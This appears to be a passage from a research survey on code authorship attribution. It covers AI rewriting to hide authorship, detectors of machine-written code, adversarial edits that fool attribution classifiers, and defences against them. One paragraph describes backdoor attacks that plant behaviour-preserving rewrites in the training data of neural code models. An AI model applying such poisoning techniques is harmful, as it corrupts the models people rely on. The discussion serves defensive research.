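ChatGPT had no such training. In *Attributing ChatGPT-Transformed Synthetic Code*, Choi, Alkinoon and colleagues had it rewrite contest programs, some written by people and some by ChatGPT itself. They ran the results through a classifier trained on code from 204 human contestants and counted each contestant it predicted as one style. The rewriting could change the predicted author, but the results fell into at most 12 styles, some much more common than others.

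The researchers then grouped the rewrites by style and trained a new classifier on these groups together with human code. Its accuracy reached 87.5%, and a simpler classifier that only distinguished ChatGPT's code from other code reached 93%. ChatGPT had replaced the original author's style with a small set of its own, so neither result means that the human author could be identified. If Alice rewrites her code with ChatGPT, this helps hide her identity, but a classifier can still often detect that she used ChatGPT.

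*Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (Pordanesh and Tan, 2026) found that success in obscuring the style of Java code also depended on the prompt given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that keeping the rewritten code working was difficult. The classifier was 95.18% accurate on unaltered code, but it predicted which repository the code came from, so it may have recognised projects rather than individual programmers' styles. The study rewrote only ten programs.

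All three studies used older classifiers. Single edits by GPT-4o misled most pretrained models fairly rarely, but a full rewrite changes far more of the evidence that a classifier uses.

### Are assistants making programmers write alike?

Programmers who use AI tools may also lose some of their individual style, even when they aren't trying to hide their authorship. In a 2025 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, 84% of developers said they used AI tools or planned to.

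In an earlier example, Alice used for loops in 90 of her 100 programs and Bob in 10 of his, so a classifier that attributed programs with for loops to Alice and the rest to Bob was right 90% of the time. Suppose an assistant now writes half of each person's programs and always uses for loops. Alice then has 95 programs with for loops and Bob has 55. The same classifier is right about 95 of Alice's programs and 45 of Bob's, or 70% overall.

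Naming styles in GitHub code seem to be converging. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, used 27 measures to describe the names in each of many repositories, such as average length and the share written like `my_count`. They calculated the average distance between repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, this distance fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. It also fell recently for the five other languages they studied, though at different times.

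Repositories whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool used longer names and followed their language's usual naming convention more closely. This is only an association, because a commit message can mention ChatGPT even if ChatGPT didn't write the code. Differences between groups also persisted. In five of the six languages, repositories were more alike if their owners were closer in the network of GitHub collaborators. Some of the remaining variation in names may therefore reflect a programmer's collaborators more than the individual programmer.

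Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 Python submissions to Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. He measured how similar submissions to the same contest were in wording, using the same TF-IDF weighting as DL-CAIS, and in general approach, using vectors from a model built for code search. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the wording gradually became more alike, but he found no such change in approach. The pattern also held among contestants who had competed before the release.

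The convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine code for loading, handling and plotting data. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge. Burtch suggests that people still choose the algorithm but leave the routine details to the assistant. Authorship classifiers rely heavily on some of those details, including names and library calls. The most unusual submissions remained about as unusual as before, so some programmers may still be easy to recognise.

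Older projects show a different pattern. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2021, 2024 and 2026 versions of 50 long-lived projects, all of which showed signs of work by coding agents by 2026. Similarity between functions fell in the Java projects and did not change significantly in the Python ones. This may be because the projects contain years of older code and have their own conventions. The study also focuses on similarity within projects, while the other two studies compare separate repositories or contestants.

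None of these studies measured whether authorship attribution has become less accurate. Greater similarity between different people's code doesn't show that it has, because an assistant might also make each person's own code more consistent. To measure the effect directly, researchers could train a classifier on code that people wrote before they adopted an assistant and test it on their later code. They would also need a comparison group without assistants, since Bogomolov and colleagues found that accuracy falls over time anyway.

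### Which model wrote the code?

Language models have recognisable coding styles. In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) gave 4,000 C programming tasks to eight models and trained classifiers to identify which model wrote each program. The best classifier, adapted from a version of CodeT5, picked the right model out of five 95.40% of the time and distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-4.1 with 97.56% accuracy. Comments were an important cue, and removing them lowered the accuracy of another classifier, BERT, from 92.65% to 85.45% on the five-model task.

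In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs written by 20 models and tested how altering the code with software affected their classifiers. "Mangled" code has shortened names. "Deobfuscated" code has been through an obfuscator and then a tool that partly restores it. The table shows the accuracy of their main classifier.

| Version of the code | 5 GPT models | 10 models | 20 models |
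|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.76% | 93.60% | 85.95% |
| Mangled | 90.02% | 89.68% | 83.61% |
| Deobfuscated | 89.92% | 89.78% | 79.94% |

(The paper's summary gives 88.5% for 20 models on the original code, which does not match its detailed results.)

Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that their classifiers rely more on structure and data flow than on names. However, they appear to have trained a separate classifier for each version of the code, so their results, like those for Balla and colleagues' minified Python, don't show how well a classifier trained on ordinary code would do on the altered versions.

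The accuracy is high partly because researchers can generate as much code from a model as they like. Tihanyi and colleagues had about 2,000 training programs per model, while the usual contest dataset has seven per person. Both studies also assumed that the true model was among the candidates, and neither tested deliberate attempts to disguise which model wrote the code.

A 2026 competition shows how much the set-up matters. SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing, and part of its Task 13 asked entrants to label code as human-written or as the work of one of ten families of language models. The score was macro F1. For a single label, F1 is

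2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of snippets given the label that deserve it, and recall is the share of snippets deserving the label that receive it. Macro F1 is the average over all labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

In the training data, 88.4% of the snippets were human-written. A classifier that labelled every snippet "human" would be 88.4% accurate on data with the same mix, but its macro F1 would be only 0.085, because its F1 would be 0.94 for that label and zero for the other ten. Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, trained a classifier with almost exactly this result, 88.4% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.086. Giving the rare labels more weight in training raised the macro F1 to 0.345. On the official test, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, achieved a macro F1 of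 0.396, compared with 0.229 for the organisers' CodeBERT baseline.

Even a correct answer identifies only the model. Many people use the same one, so this says little about who asked for the code.

### Did a person or a model write it?

Detectors of machine-written code do very well when the test code resembles their training code. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.971 with a random forest that relied largely on indentation and blank lines. Any formatting tool can change these, but detectors can also use other evidence. In *Whodunit* (2024), a classifier separated GPT-4's solutions to contest problems from human ones with an F1 of 0.91, which fell only to 0.89 without easily changed features such as whitespace.

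In ordinary software, the differences may be smaller. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that code written with AI help was structurally close to comparable human code, though it had more comments.

#### New languages and new kinds of software

The main part of Task 13 tested detectors on unfamiliar code. The 500,000 training snippets were solutions to algorithmic problems, written in Python (91%), C++ and Java. The test added other languages, including JavaScript, C#, PHP and Go, as well as research and production code. The table gives macro F1 scores, including those reported in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken, 2026).

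| Detector | Familiar kinds of code | Test with new languages and domains |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT (organisers' baseline) | Not given | 0.305 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.991 | 0.450 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters (Skurla and colleagues) | Not given | 0.698 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters (Berdichevsky and colleagues) | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| UniXcoder (Chauhan and Nur) | 0.993 | 0.845 |

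The last score may not be comparable with the others, because Chauhan and Nur may have used a smaller labelled sample. They give separate results for human and machine code, which requires labels, and the labels of the official test set were secret.

The two Qwen models scored almost the same on familiar code but very differently on the test, so a detector's score on familiar code is a poor guide to how well it will do on other code. CodeBERT did worse than random guessing, which would score about 0.5. Giving every snippet the same label would score 0.33 on an evenly split test, so CodeBERT may have been labeling nearly all the snippets the same way.

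Some of the failures came from a badly placed threshold. Gemma 3 scored only 0.480 when it labeled snippets machine-written at the usual 50% confidence, but its score rose to 0.698 when Skurla and colleagues raised the threshold to 100%. The model could still partly separate machine-written code from the rest, but it had classified too much code as machine-written at the lower threshold.

Mistakes of this kind can lead to false accusations. Chauhan and Nur report that their detector recognised 76% of human-written test snippets and attributed the other 24% to a machine. They conclude that a person should review the result before any serious decision. These errors occurred because the detector had learned from human code in one setting and the human test code came from another, where it looked different. No one had disguised it.

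#### Code that someone has disguised

Deliberate edits can cause errors even in familiar languages and on familiar tasks. Bisztray and colleagues cite CodeMirage, a 2025 benchmark in which the F1 score for detection fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after a different model paraphrased the code. Training on more languages and domains might fix many errors caused by unfamiliar code, but it might not help against someone who changes the code in response to the detector.

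In another part of Task 13, entrants had to distinguish between human code, ordinary machine code, machine code generated to look human, and hybrid code, which a person had started and a model had completed or partly written. Skurla and colleagues scored 0.686, compared with 0.481 for the CodeBERT baseline and 0.25 for random guessing. In their follow-up analysis on related data, hybrid code was the hardest to recognise, and their system most often confused it with machine code.

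The code made to look human was thus not the hardest category, but the test of deliberate disguise was fairly mild, because the training data contained labelled examples of such code and no one revised the test snippets after seeing a detector's answers, as attackers do in the tree search.

The hybrid label also doesn't identify which lines the person wrote and which the model wrote. Version histories often don't record this either, so labels from `git blame` may attribute an assistant's lines to a programmer. A classifier trained on such labels could learn some of the assistant's style as the programmer's.

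## Can the classifiers be made more robust?

Defenders can train a classifier on edited programs, rewrite every program into a standard form before classifying it, or classify several altered copies of each program and take a vote. Each defence makes known attacks less successful, but none reliably stops attacks that use edits it doesn't cover. These defences can also reduce accuracy more in authorship attribution than in classifying function, because the features they suppress are part of the evidence of who wrote the code.

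### Adding adversarial examples to the training data

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Zhang and colleagues tried it on classifiers of program function in 2020. They ran MHM, their random renaming attack, on programs from the training set until they had 2,000 adversarial examples, and mixed these with the 38,924 original training programs. They trained an LSTM and an ASTNN from scratch on the combined set, then attacked both with MHM.

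| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Implied robust accuracy, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 92.9% | 71.3% | 26.7% |
| LSTM, adversarially trained | 94.0% | 46.4% | 50.4% |
| ASTNN, ordinary | 98.2% | 92.1% | 7.8% |
| ASTNN, adversarially trained | 98.1% | 54.7% | 44.4% |

Enlarging the training set by about 5% made both models much more robust and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues explain that the new examples break the link between labels and names such as `sushu`. When they varied the number of added examples from 1,000 to 3,000, more examples made the models harder to attack, but clean accuracy tended to fall beyond a certain number.

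MHM still succeeded about half the time, and 2,000 examples cover only a tiny share of the possible edits. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* describes the ideal form of adversarial training as choosing the model's parameters *w* to achieve

min_*w* average_(*x*, *y*) max_*q* *L*(*w*, *q*(*x*), *y*)

where *q* runs over all sequences of up to *k* allowed edits and *L* is the model's error on the true label *y*. The inner part finds the most damaging version of each program, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce its average error on those versions. The full search is too expensive. Ten kinds of edit already give 100,000 sequences of length five, and the most damaging one can change whenever training changes the model.

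The paper's shortcut is to generate versions of each program with very few edits before training, then train on whichever version currently causes the largest error. The task was to predict a method's name from its code. On one Java dataset, the attacker lowered an ordinary model's F1 score by 32 points but the adversarially trained model's by only 4. Training on single edits also protected the model against longer sequences of the same kinds of edit.

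Protecting a classifier against one attack doesn't always protect it against another. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* gave CodeBERT extra training on adversarial examples for clone detection. The table shows its accuracy on new adversarial examples after this training.

| Source of the extra training examples | Accuracy on CARROT's examples | Accuracy on CODA's examples |
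|---|---|---|
| CARROT | 83.15% | 38.51% |
| CODA | 94.44% | 89.78% |

CODA changes loops and other structures as well as names, which may be why training on its examples helped against both attacks. The same study also gave CodeBERT this kind of extra training for authorship attribution. Its accuracy on unedited code was 90.35% before the extra training and between 89.39% and 90.91% afterwards, depending on which attack supplied the examples.

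The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes adversarial training as the main defence for code models. According to the survey, a poor choice of edits can make a model worse on ordinary code or leave it exposed to new attacks. In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a variant similar to ContraBERT that introduces the edits during pretraining. They used six kinds of edit, including renaming variables and swapping loops. When the model classified programs by function, this raised accuracy on edited programs by a median of 3.6 percentage points without lowering it on ordinary ones. It recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the edits. The test used the same kinds of edit as the training, so He and colleagues do not claim robustness to others.

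### Rewriting programs into a normal form

Wang and colleagues try to undo the attacker's edits before the classifier receives the program. Their method, Normalize-and-Predict, rewrites every training program into a normal form, a standard version shared by all programs that a chosen set of edits can turn into one another. It trains the classifier on these normal forms and does the same rewriting to each new program before classifying it. If a program and its disguised version have the same normal form, the classifier gives the same answer for both.

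Finding an exact normal form could require listing every variant of a program, and the number of variants can grow exponentially with the number of edits. Wang and colleagues therefore use a faster approximation. It counts 16 features, such as for loops and C-style input and output calls, and applies rules that lower the total until no rule can lower it further. The total is a whole number that falls at every step and can't go below zero, so the process always ends.

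Three of the rules change the program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. They turn for loops into while loops, replace `scanf` and `printf` with `cin` and `cout`, and change every whole-number variable to `long long`, the largest of the standard types. The result is this normal form:

```cpp
#include <stdio.h>
#include <iostream>

int main() {
    long long n, sum = 0;
    std::cin >> n;
    long long i = 1;
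    while (i <= n) {
        sum += i;
        i++;
    }
    std::cout << sum << "\n";
    return 0;
}
```

The edited version of the program, which already had a while loop and `cout`, ends up almost the same. The only difference is that it has `ans` where this one has `sum`. Normalisation has cancelled two of the three edits, but the renaming is still there. (In the paper's own illustration the normal form keeps `printf`, which contradicts its list of rules. Either choice would work if the software always made the same one.)

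Wang and colleagues tested the method on the set of 204 contest authors, against the tree-search attack by Quiring and colleagues. The normaliser covers 35 of the attack's 42 edits. The table shows the share of programs that each model attributed correctly.

| Test programs | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, adversarially trained | LSTM, normalised | Random forest, ordinary | Random forest, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
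| Unaltered | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 90.4% | 76.1% |
| Attacked with the 35 covered edits | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% | 13.2% | 72.3% |
| Attacked with all 42 edits | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% | 0.8% | 70.2% |
| Attacked with the other 7 edits, starting from the normal form | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% | 10.2% | 37.3% |

With a perfect normaliser, the 35 covered edits would have no effect. In practice they lowered the normalised LSTM's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and the random forest's by 3.8, so the approximate normaliser must sometimes give a program and its edited version different normal forms.

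The last row of the table shows an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it. The attacker uses only edits that the normaliser does not undo, which rename variables and functions or move a function's code into the places that call it. Against the normalised models, this attack did more damage than the one with all 42 edits, probably because the larger attack spent much of its search on changes that the normaliser then undid.

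Robust accuracy depends on the most damaging edits the attacker is allowed. The normalised LSTM scored 71.5% against the standard attack, but an attacker with all 42 edits could also produce the programs from the adaptive attack, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 49.9%. A defence can therefore look much better than it is if researchers test it only with attacks designed for undefended models.

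The comparison is somewhat unfair to adversarial training. The tree search takes minutes to produce one adversarial example, so Wang and colleagues weakened it during training. They cut its maximum depth from 25 edits to 5 and the number of random sequences per node from 50 to 10, and generated new examples only once per pass through the data. The resulting model was about 60% accurate against the weakened attack but only 25.1% against the full one. Even with these shortcuts, adversarial training took more than 20 days, while normalising the whole dataset took less than 12 hours. Wang and colleagues also could not apply this kind of training to the random forest, which doesn't learn by gradual updates.

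Wang and colleagues suggest normalising the edits that an attacker can reverse and using adversarial training for the rest, but they did not test this combination.

Standardising style has also done poorly against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the trained model makes a chosen mistake whenever the pattern appears. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) used behaviour-preserving rewrites as the pattern. Standardising style had very limited success against this attack, though it may help when the imposed style overlaps with the planted pattern.

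### Training on imitations of other authors

RoPGen, which Li and colleagues designed for authorship, is a more elaborate form of adversarial training. It has three parts.

1. **Imitated copies.** RoPGen rewrites each training program in the styles of other authors but keeps the original label. If Alice wrote the summing program, the training set gains a version with Bob's while loop and variable names, still labelled "Alice".
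2. **Slightly edited copies.** It takes sequences of edits that misled the original classifier and applies them to every training program. If such sequences are hard to obtain, it changes one style attribute at a time instead.
3. **Sub-networks.** At each training step, it trains the whole network on the original programs and imitated copies, and trains smaller parts of the same network on the slightly edited copies.

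Each sub-network consists of the first part of every layer. In a layer with 100 nodes, one sub-network might use the first 80 nodes and another the first 90. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

*L* = *L*(whole network) + *L*(sub-network 1) + … + *L*(sub-network *n*)

where each term is an error on the true author. The sub-networks share their parameters with the whole network, so improving one changes the others. The aim is for the network to represent an author's style in several ways, so that a small edit is less likely to disturb all of them. For DL-CAIS on the C++ contest programs, Li and colleagues used three sub-networks, each with at least 80% of the nodes.

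They then attacked the classifiers with their own imitation and hiding methods, which use no queries, and with the tree search limited to three edits. The table gives results for the 204 C++ contest authors.

| Measure | DL-CAIS, ordinary | DL-CAIS, RoPGen | PbNN, ordinary | PbNN, RoPGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.2% | 92.1% | 84.8% | 67.6% |
| Hiding without queries | 94.8% | 15.0% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
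| Imitation without queries | 43.9% | 3.4% | 36.8% | 6.3% |
| Hiding by tree search | 87.7% | 58.3% | 81.3% | 60.0% |
| Imitation by tree search | 22.2% | 19.4% | 9.7% | 5.1% |

RoPGen nearly eliminated imitation by attacks that don't query the classifier, but the tree search still hid the author of more than half the programs that the classifiers had attributed correctly. To see why, Li and colleagues removed parts of RoPGen and retrained DL-CAIS each time.

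| Training method | Hiding without queries | Hiding by tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 87.7% |
| Imitated copies only | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Imitated and slightly edited copies, no sub-networks | 15.4% | 62.7% |
| Slightly edited copies and sub-networks, no imitated copies | 65.0% | 61.3% |
| Full RoPGen | 15.0% | 58.3% |

Each kind of copy mainly protects against the attack it resembles. The same tool produces the imitated copies and the attack without queries, so the fall in success rate from 94.8% to 15.0% comes partly from training on the test attack. Adding sub-networks lowered the two success rates by only 0.4 and 4.4 percentage points. When Li and colleagues instead used simple adversarial training with examples from the tree search alone, hiding without queries succeeded 100% of the time.

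RoPGen gave DL-CAIS almost no protection against imitation by tree search, whatever the limit on edits.

| Edits allowed | Hiding, ordinary | Hiding, RoPGen | Imitation, ordinary | Imitation, RoPGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2% | 28.3% | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 87.7% | 58.3% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 66.6% | 38.8% | 37.7% |

Quiring and colleagues did not limit their attack this tightly, so these figures probably understate how effective their attack could be against a classifier trained with RoPGen.

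Across four datasets, RoPGen raised DL-CAIS's accuracy on clean programs by an average of 2.6 percentage points and lowered PbNN's by 6.5. The C++ contest set has only seven training files per author, so extra copies may help a classifier learn, as they seem to have done for DL-CAIS. The copies may have introduced more new tokens and paths than PbNN could handle, but Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. Training PbNN on the C++ set took about 98 minutes with RoPGen and 66 seconds without it, but classifying a program took about the same time.

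### Voting on altered copies

Attack success rates cover only the attacks researchers have tried. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes that most heuristic defences for image classifiers later failed against stronger attackers. The alternative is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer.

Randomised smoothing produces such certificates for images. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and the most common label wins. A small change to the image has little effect on the overall mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. *Position* (2025), which argues that certificates do not yet make a model secure, gives the size of the change that the majority can withstand as

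*r* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

where σ is the amount of noise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are cautious estimates of the shares of copies that receive the two most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5, *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.1, then *r* is about 0.64.

This kind of noise cannot be added to program text, but identifiers can be changed at random. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023) used random renaming to find programs that a model had probably misclassified. In 2026, Han and colleagues used random changes to identifiers to derive a certificate for code. Their method, EnBecome, makes 100 copies of a program. In each copy, it picks 90% of the identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, so `sum` might become `sQum` everywhere it occurs. The classifier labels all the copies,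 and EnBecome returns the most common label. The method requires no retraining and no access to the model's parameters.

#### How the certificate works

Suppose a program has *h* identifiers, each copy keeps *k* of them unaltered, and an attacker renames *r* of them. If the alterations completely hide the original names, the attacker can affect only those copies that keep at least one of the renamed identifiers. The probability of this is

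β = 1 − C(*h* − *r*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Let *p*_low and *p*_high be cautious lower and upper estimates of the probability that the classifier labels a random copy correctly. EnBecome certifies the program against *r* renamings if

*p*_low − β × *p*_high > 0.5

because the correct label then keeps its majority.

If a program has ten identifiers, each copy keeps one, and the attacker renames four, then β is 0.4. If the classifier labels all 100 copies correctly, *p*_low is about 0.93 and *p*_high is almost 1. The left side is then about 0.53, so the certificate covers any renaming of up to four identifiers. With five renamings, the left side falls to about 0.43 and there is no guarantee. The estimates allow a 0.1% chance of error.

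The certificate is not a strict guarantee for the method Han and colleagues tested, because its proof has two weaknesses. First, the proof assumes that altering a name hides it completely, but EnBecome changes only some characters. If an attacker renames `sum` to `total`, the altered copies might contain `sQum` and `totaal`, which a classifier can still tell apart. Second, the proof multiplies two probabilities as if the classifier's accuracy didn't depend on which names a copy keeps. Leaving out *p*_high would fix the second problem and barely change the example. Fixing the first would require replacing the chosen names with a neutral placeholder, which might affect accuracy.

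#### Results and coverage

The defect detection and clone detection results below are for CodeBERT, and the attack success rates for both tasks are averages over the MHM, ALERT and CODA attacks.

| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, with voting | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, with voting | Identifiers certified, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 61.86% | 62.15% | 42.43% | 9.74% | 1.63 of 6.55 |
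| Clone detection | 96.72% | 96.72% | 21.51% | 1.33% | 2.39 of 8.20 |
| Functionality (OJ) | Not given | 96.72% | 32.10% | 1.93% | Not given |

On defect detection, voting also did better than RoPGen, which lowered the attack success rate to 21.77%. But voting is slower, taking 0.7 seconds per prediction for defect detection and 1.5 seconds for clone detection, compared with about 0.01 seconds for a model trained with RoPGen. Using 1,000 or 10,000 copies instead of 100 did not improve the results further.

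The certificate covers only renaming, and usually only a few names, but MHM can rename every variable in a program, and CODA also rewrites loops and branches. Voting reduced CODA's success rate on defect detection from 44.39% to 11.70%, but without a guarantee against structural edits. Han and colleagues do not describe an attack designed to defeat the vote, so the low attack success rates could be as optimistic as the normalised LSTM's 71.5%.

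### What robustness costs in each task

A functionality classifier can ignore names because they don't determine the correct label. The network of Mou and colleagues ignores them, so it has a stronger guarantee against renaming than EnBecome and needs no voting. Existing models may still lose a little accuracy if they ignore names.

In authorship attribution, ignoring a feature that an attacker can edit usually means ignoring evidence of who wrote the code. The accuracy ceiling describes this loss, which probably explains some of the 10 to 14 percentage points of clean accuracy that Wang and colleagues' classifiers lost through normalisation. Normalising names as well would close the gap that their adaptive attack used, but it would remove more evidence.

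Adversarial training may reduce authorship classifiers' clean accuracy less than deleting a cue would, because it doesn't remove the cue entirely. Results vary, even on the same 204 authors. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Wang and colleagues' LSTM by 11.7 percentage points, while in Li and colleagues' study, simple adversarial training raised that of DL-CAIS from 88.2% to 92.6%. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues added edited programs to the originals, whereas Wang and colleagues appear to have replaced the originals with edited programs.

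More powerful edits would make adversarial training harder for authorship classifiers. If RoPGen's imitations were perfect, the training set would contain the same code under two authors' names, and more training could not teach the classifier to tell the two authors apart on that code.

Han and colleagues did not test whether voting protects authorship classifiers. It would probably work less well for them, because each copy alters most of the names that help identify the author. People who want to hide their authorship can also rename every variable, making far more changes than the certificates cover.

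Whether the cost is worthwhile depends on how many programs an attacker has disguised. On unaltered programs, Wang and colleagues' ordinary LSTM was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the normalised one. When each faced the attack that hurt it most, the normalised LSTM was 49.0 points more accurate. If *p* is the share of disguised programs, the normalised LSTM is right more often overall when

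49.0 × *p* > 9.7 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is above about 17%. For the random forest, the same calculation gives about 28%.

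## Can attribution be trusted as evidence, and can programmers hide from it?

The attacks described so far count as successful if they make one trained classifier give a wrong answer. That is not enough for a programmer who wants to stay anonymous, because an investigator can check the other names near the top of the ranking or retrain the classifier on altered code. Even when nobody has disguised their code, a classifier can mislead investigators by naming an innocent person.

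*I still know it's you!* (Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), the final version of a 2022 study, is concerned with people who write anti-censorship tools under a pseudonym and have also published code under their real names. On 2 November 2023, more than 20 developers of such tools took their software offline at the same time. Horlboge and colleagues read this as a likely sign of concerted action against the developers in China, but know of no reports that a state has used automated attribution.

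### What anonymity would require

Suppose Alice disguises a program and an investigator's classifier scores four suspects. The scores are invented.

| Result | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong author named | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Author hidden | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, Alice's attack succeeds by the usual definition, but an investigator who questions the top two suspects will still find her. In the second row, the scores give no reason to suspect her more than anyone else.

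Horlboge and colleagues call a program *k*-anonymous if at least *k* − 1 other people have the same score as the true author and nobody has the top score alone. The second row is 4-anonymous. Alice doesn't know which classifier the investigator will use, so ideally the program would be *k*-anonymous under every possible attribution method.

No tool can hide the author of every program from every possible attribution method while preserving what the program does. Suppose one could, and Alice and Bob gave it two programs that behave the same. If the outputs differed, someone could build an attribution method that looked for the difference, so the tool would have to produce identical text for both. It would produce different text for programs that behave differently, because it preserves behaviour. Comparing outputs would then reveal whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm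 can decide in every case.

A particular program might still be safe from a particular classifier. To measure this, Horlboge and colleagues take the *k* scores closest to the true author's, including her own, and calculate

uncertainty = 1 − (highest score − lowest score)

For *k* = 3, Alice's uncertainty is 1 − (0.48 − 0.05) = 0.57 in the first row and 1 in the second. As a rule of thumb, they consider an author protected if this uncertainty is above 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of suspects. With 30 suspects, the threshold is about 0.97.

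The measure reflects only how well the true author is protected. If Bob scored 0.97 and the other three scored 0.01 each, Alice would have a perfect uncertainty of 1 while the investigator pursued Bob. The measure also depends on how a classifier spreads its confidence. On unaltered contest code, the random forest's average uncertainty was 0.84, even though it named the right author 68.8% of the time.

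### Four disguises and an investigator who adapts

Horlboge and colleagues tested four ways to disguise C programs:

- **Normalisation** applies 13 rules that give variables generic names, reduce the variety of number types and simplify control structures.
- **Imitation** uses the tree search by Quiring and colleagues.
- **Stunnix**, a commercial obfuscator, scrambles names, constants and strings but keeps the program's structure.
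- **Tigress**, a stronger obfuscator, merges functions and translates them into instructions for an interpreter that it adds to the program.

Horlboge and colleagues attacked the random forest and DL-CAIS using contest solutions to the same eight problems by 30 programmers, so guessing would be right 3.3% of the time. In the first test, the investigator had trained the classifiers on ordinary code and didn't know about the disguise. In the second, the investigator applied the same disguise to the suspects' known programs and retrained the classifiers on the results. The researchers give the exact accuracies in the 2022 version.

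| Disguise | Random forest, unaware | Random forest, retrained | DL-CAIS, unaware | DL-CAIS, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | – | 75.4% | – |
| Normalisation | 20.4% | 53.3% | 14.6% | 52.9% |
| Imitation | 11.7% | 68.8% | 5.0% | 56.3% |
| Stunnix | 37.1% | 62.5% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Tigress | 3.3% | 24.6% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

Imitation seemed to protect programmers very well, but it gave very little protection once the investigator retrained the classifier. Even Tigress, which had reduced both classifiers to guessing, left enough evidence to identify some authors.

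The accuracy figures after retraining for normalisation and imitation are probably too high, because those tests mixed disguised files with the originals. If the random forest still attributed 68.8% of the originals correctly, its 53.3% average implies about 38% for the normalised files, which is still nearly twice the 20.4% before retraining.

The second dataset held code by 81 GitHub developers, with one repository per developer kept for testing. This task was harder, and the classifiers identified the right developer only 28.4% and 34.6% of the time on undisguised code. Imitation gave no protection because its edits were designed for contest code. After retraining, accuracy was above 30% for every disguise except Tigress, so the random forest did slightly better than on unaltered code. With Tigress, accuracy was at most 8%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

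#### What the strongest disguise left behind

Tigress makes the program build its text strings as it runs, so the strings do not appear in the code. But longer strings need more code to build them, which reveals their length. Tigress also hides the names of library functions, but it keeps the types of their arguments and sometimes copies an argument's name from the library. The functions `abs` and `close` both take an integer and return an integer, but a classifier can tell them apart because Tigress leaves the argument name `__x` for `abs` and `filedes` for `close`.

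Horlboge and colleagues then removed these clues one by one. They padded the strings, included every standard header and added a call to every library function in the dataset. Accuracy after retraining fell to 7.1% for the random forest and 5.8% for DL-CAIS. But they had to examine the classifiers and the other suspects' code, which a programmer trying to hide usually can't do. Once the programmer publishes the code, an investigator can also wait years for a better classifier.

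Obfuscation also has a drawback for open-source developers, who need other people to read and improve their code. *Feasibility of deception in code attribution* (2019) proposes edits that hide an author's style but keep the code readable. Language models could also produce readable rewrites. When Horlboge and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to change the style of contest programs, 11% of the results had syntax errors and another 37% crashed or behaved differently. Newer models would probably break fewer programs, but the study doesn't show whether their rewrites would still hide the author after the classifier is retrained.

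The tests had only 30 and 81 suspects, which made them fairly easy for the investigator. A longer list would protect programmers better, but the investigator chooses the list and may have other reasons to keep it short.

### When the true author is not on the list

An ordinary attribution classifier always ranks someone first, even when the true author is not among the candidates. Every possible answer is then wrong, but the output may look the same as when the true author is included.

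*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks (2023)* describes several ways to avoid forcing a match to one of the suspects. A model can include "none of these people" as a possible answer, or give no answer when its confidence is low. Investigators can also use verification, which may reject every suspect.

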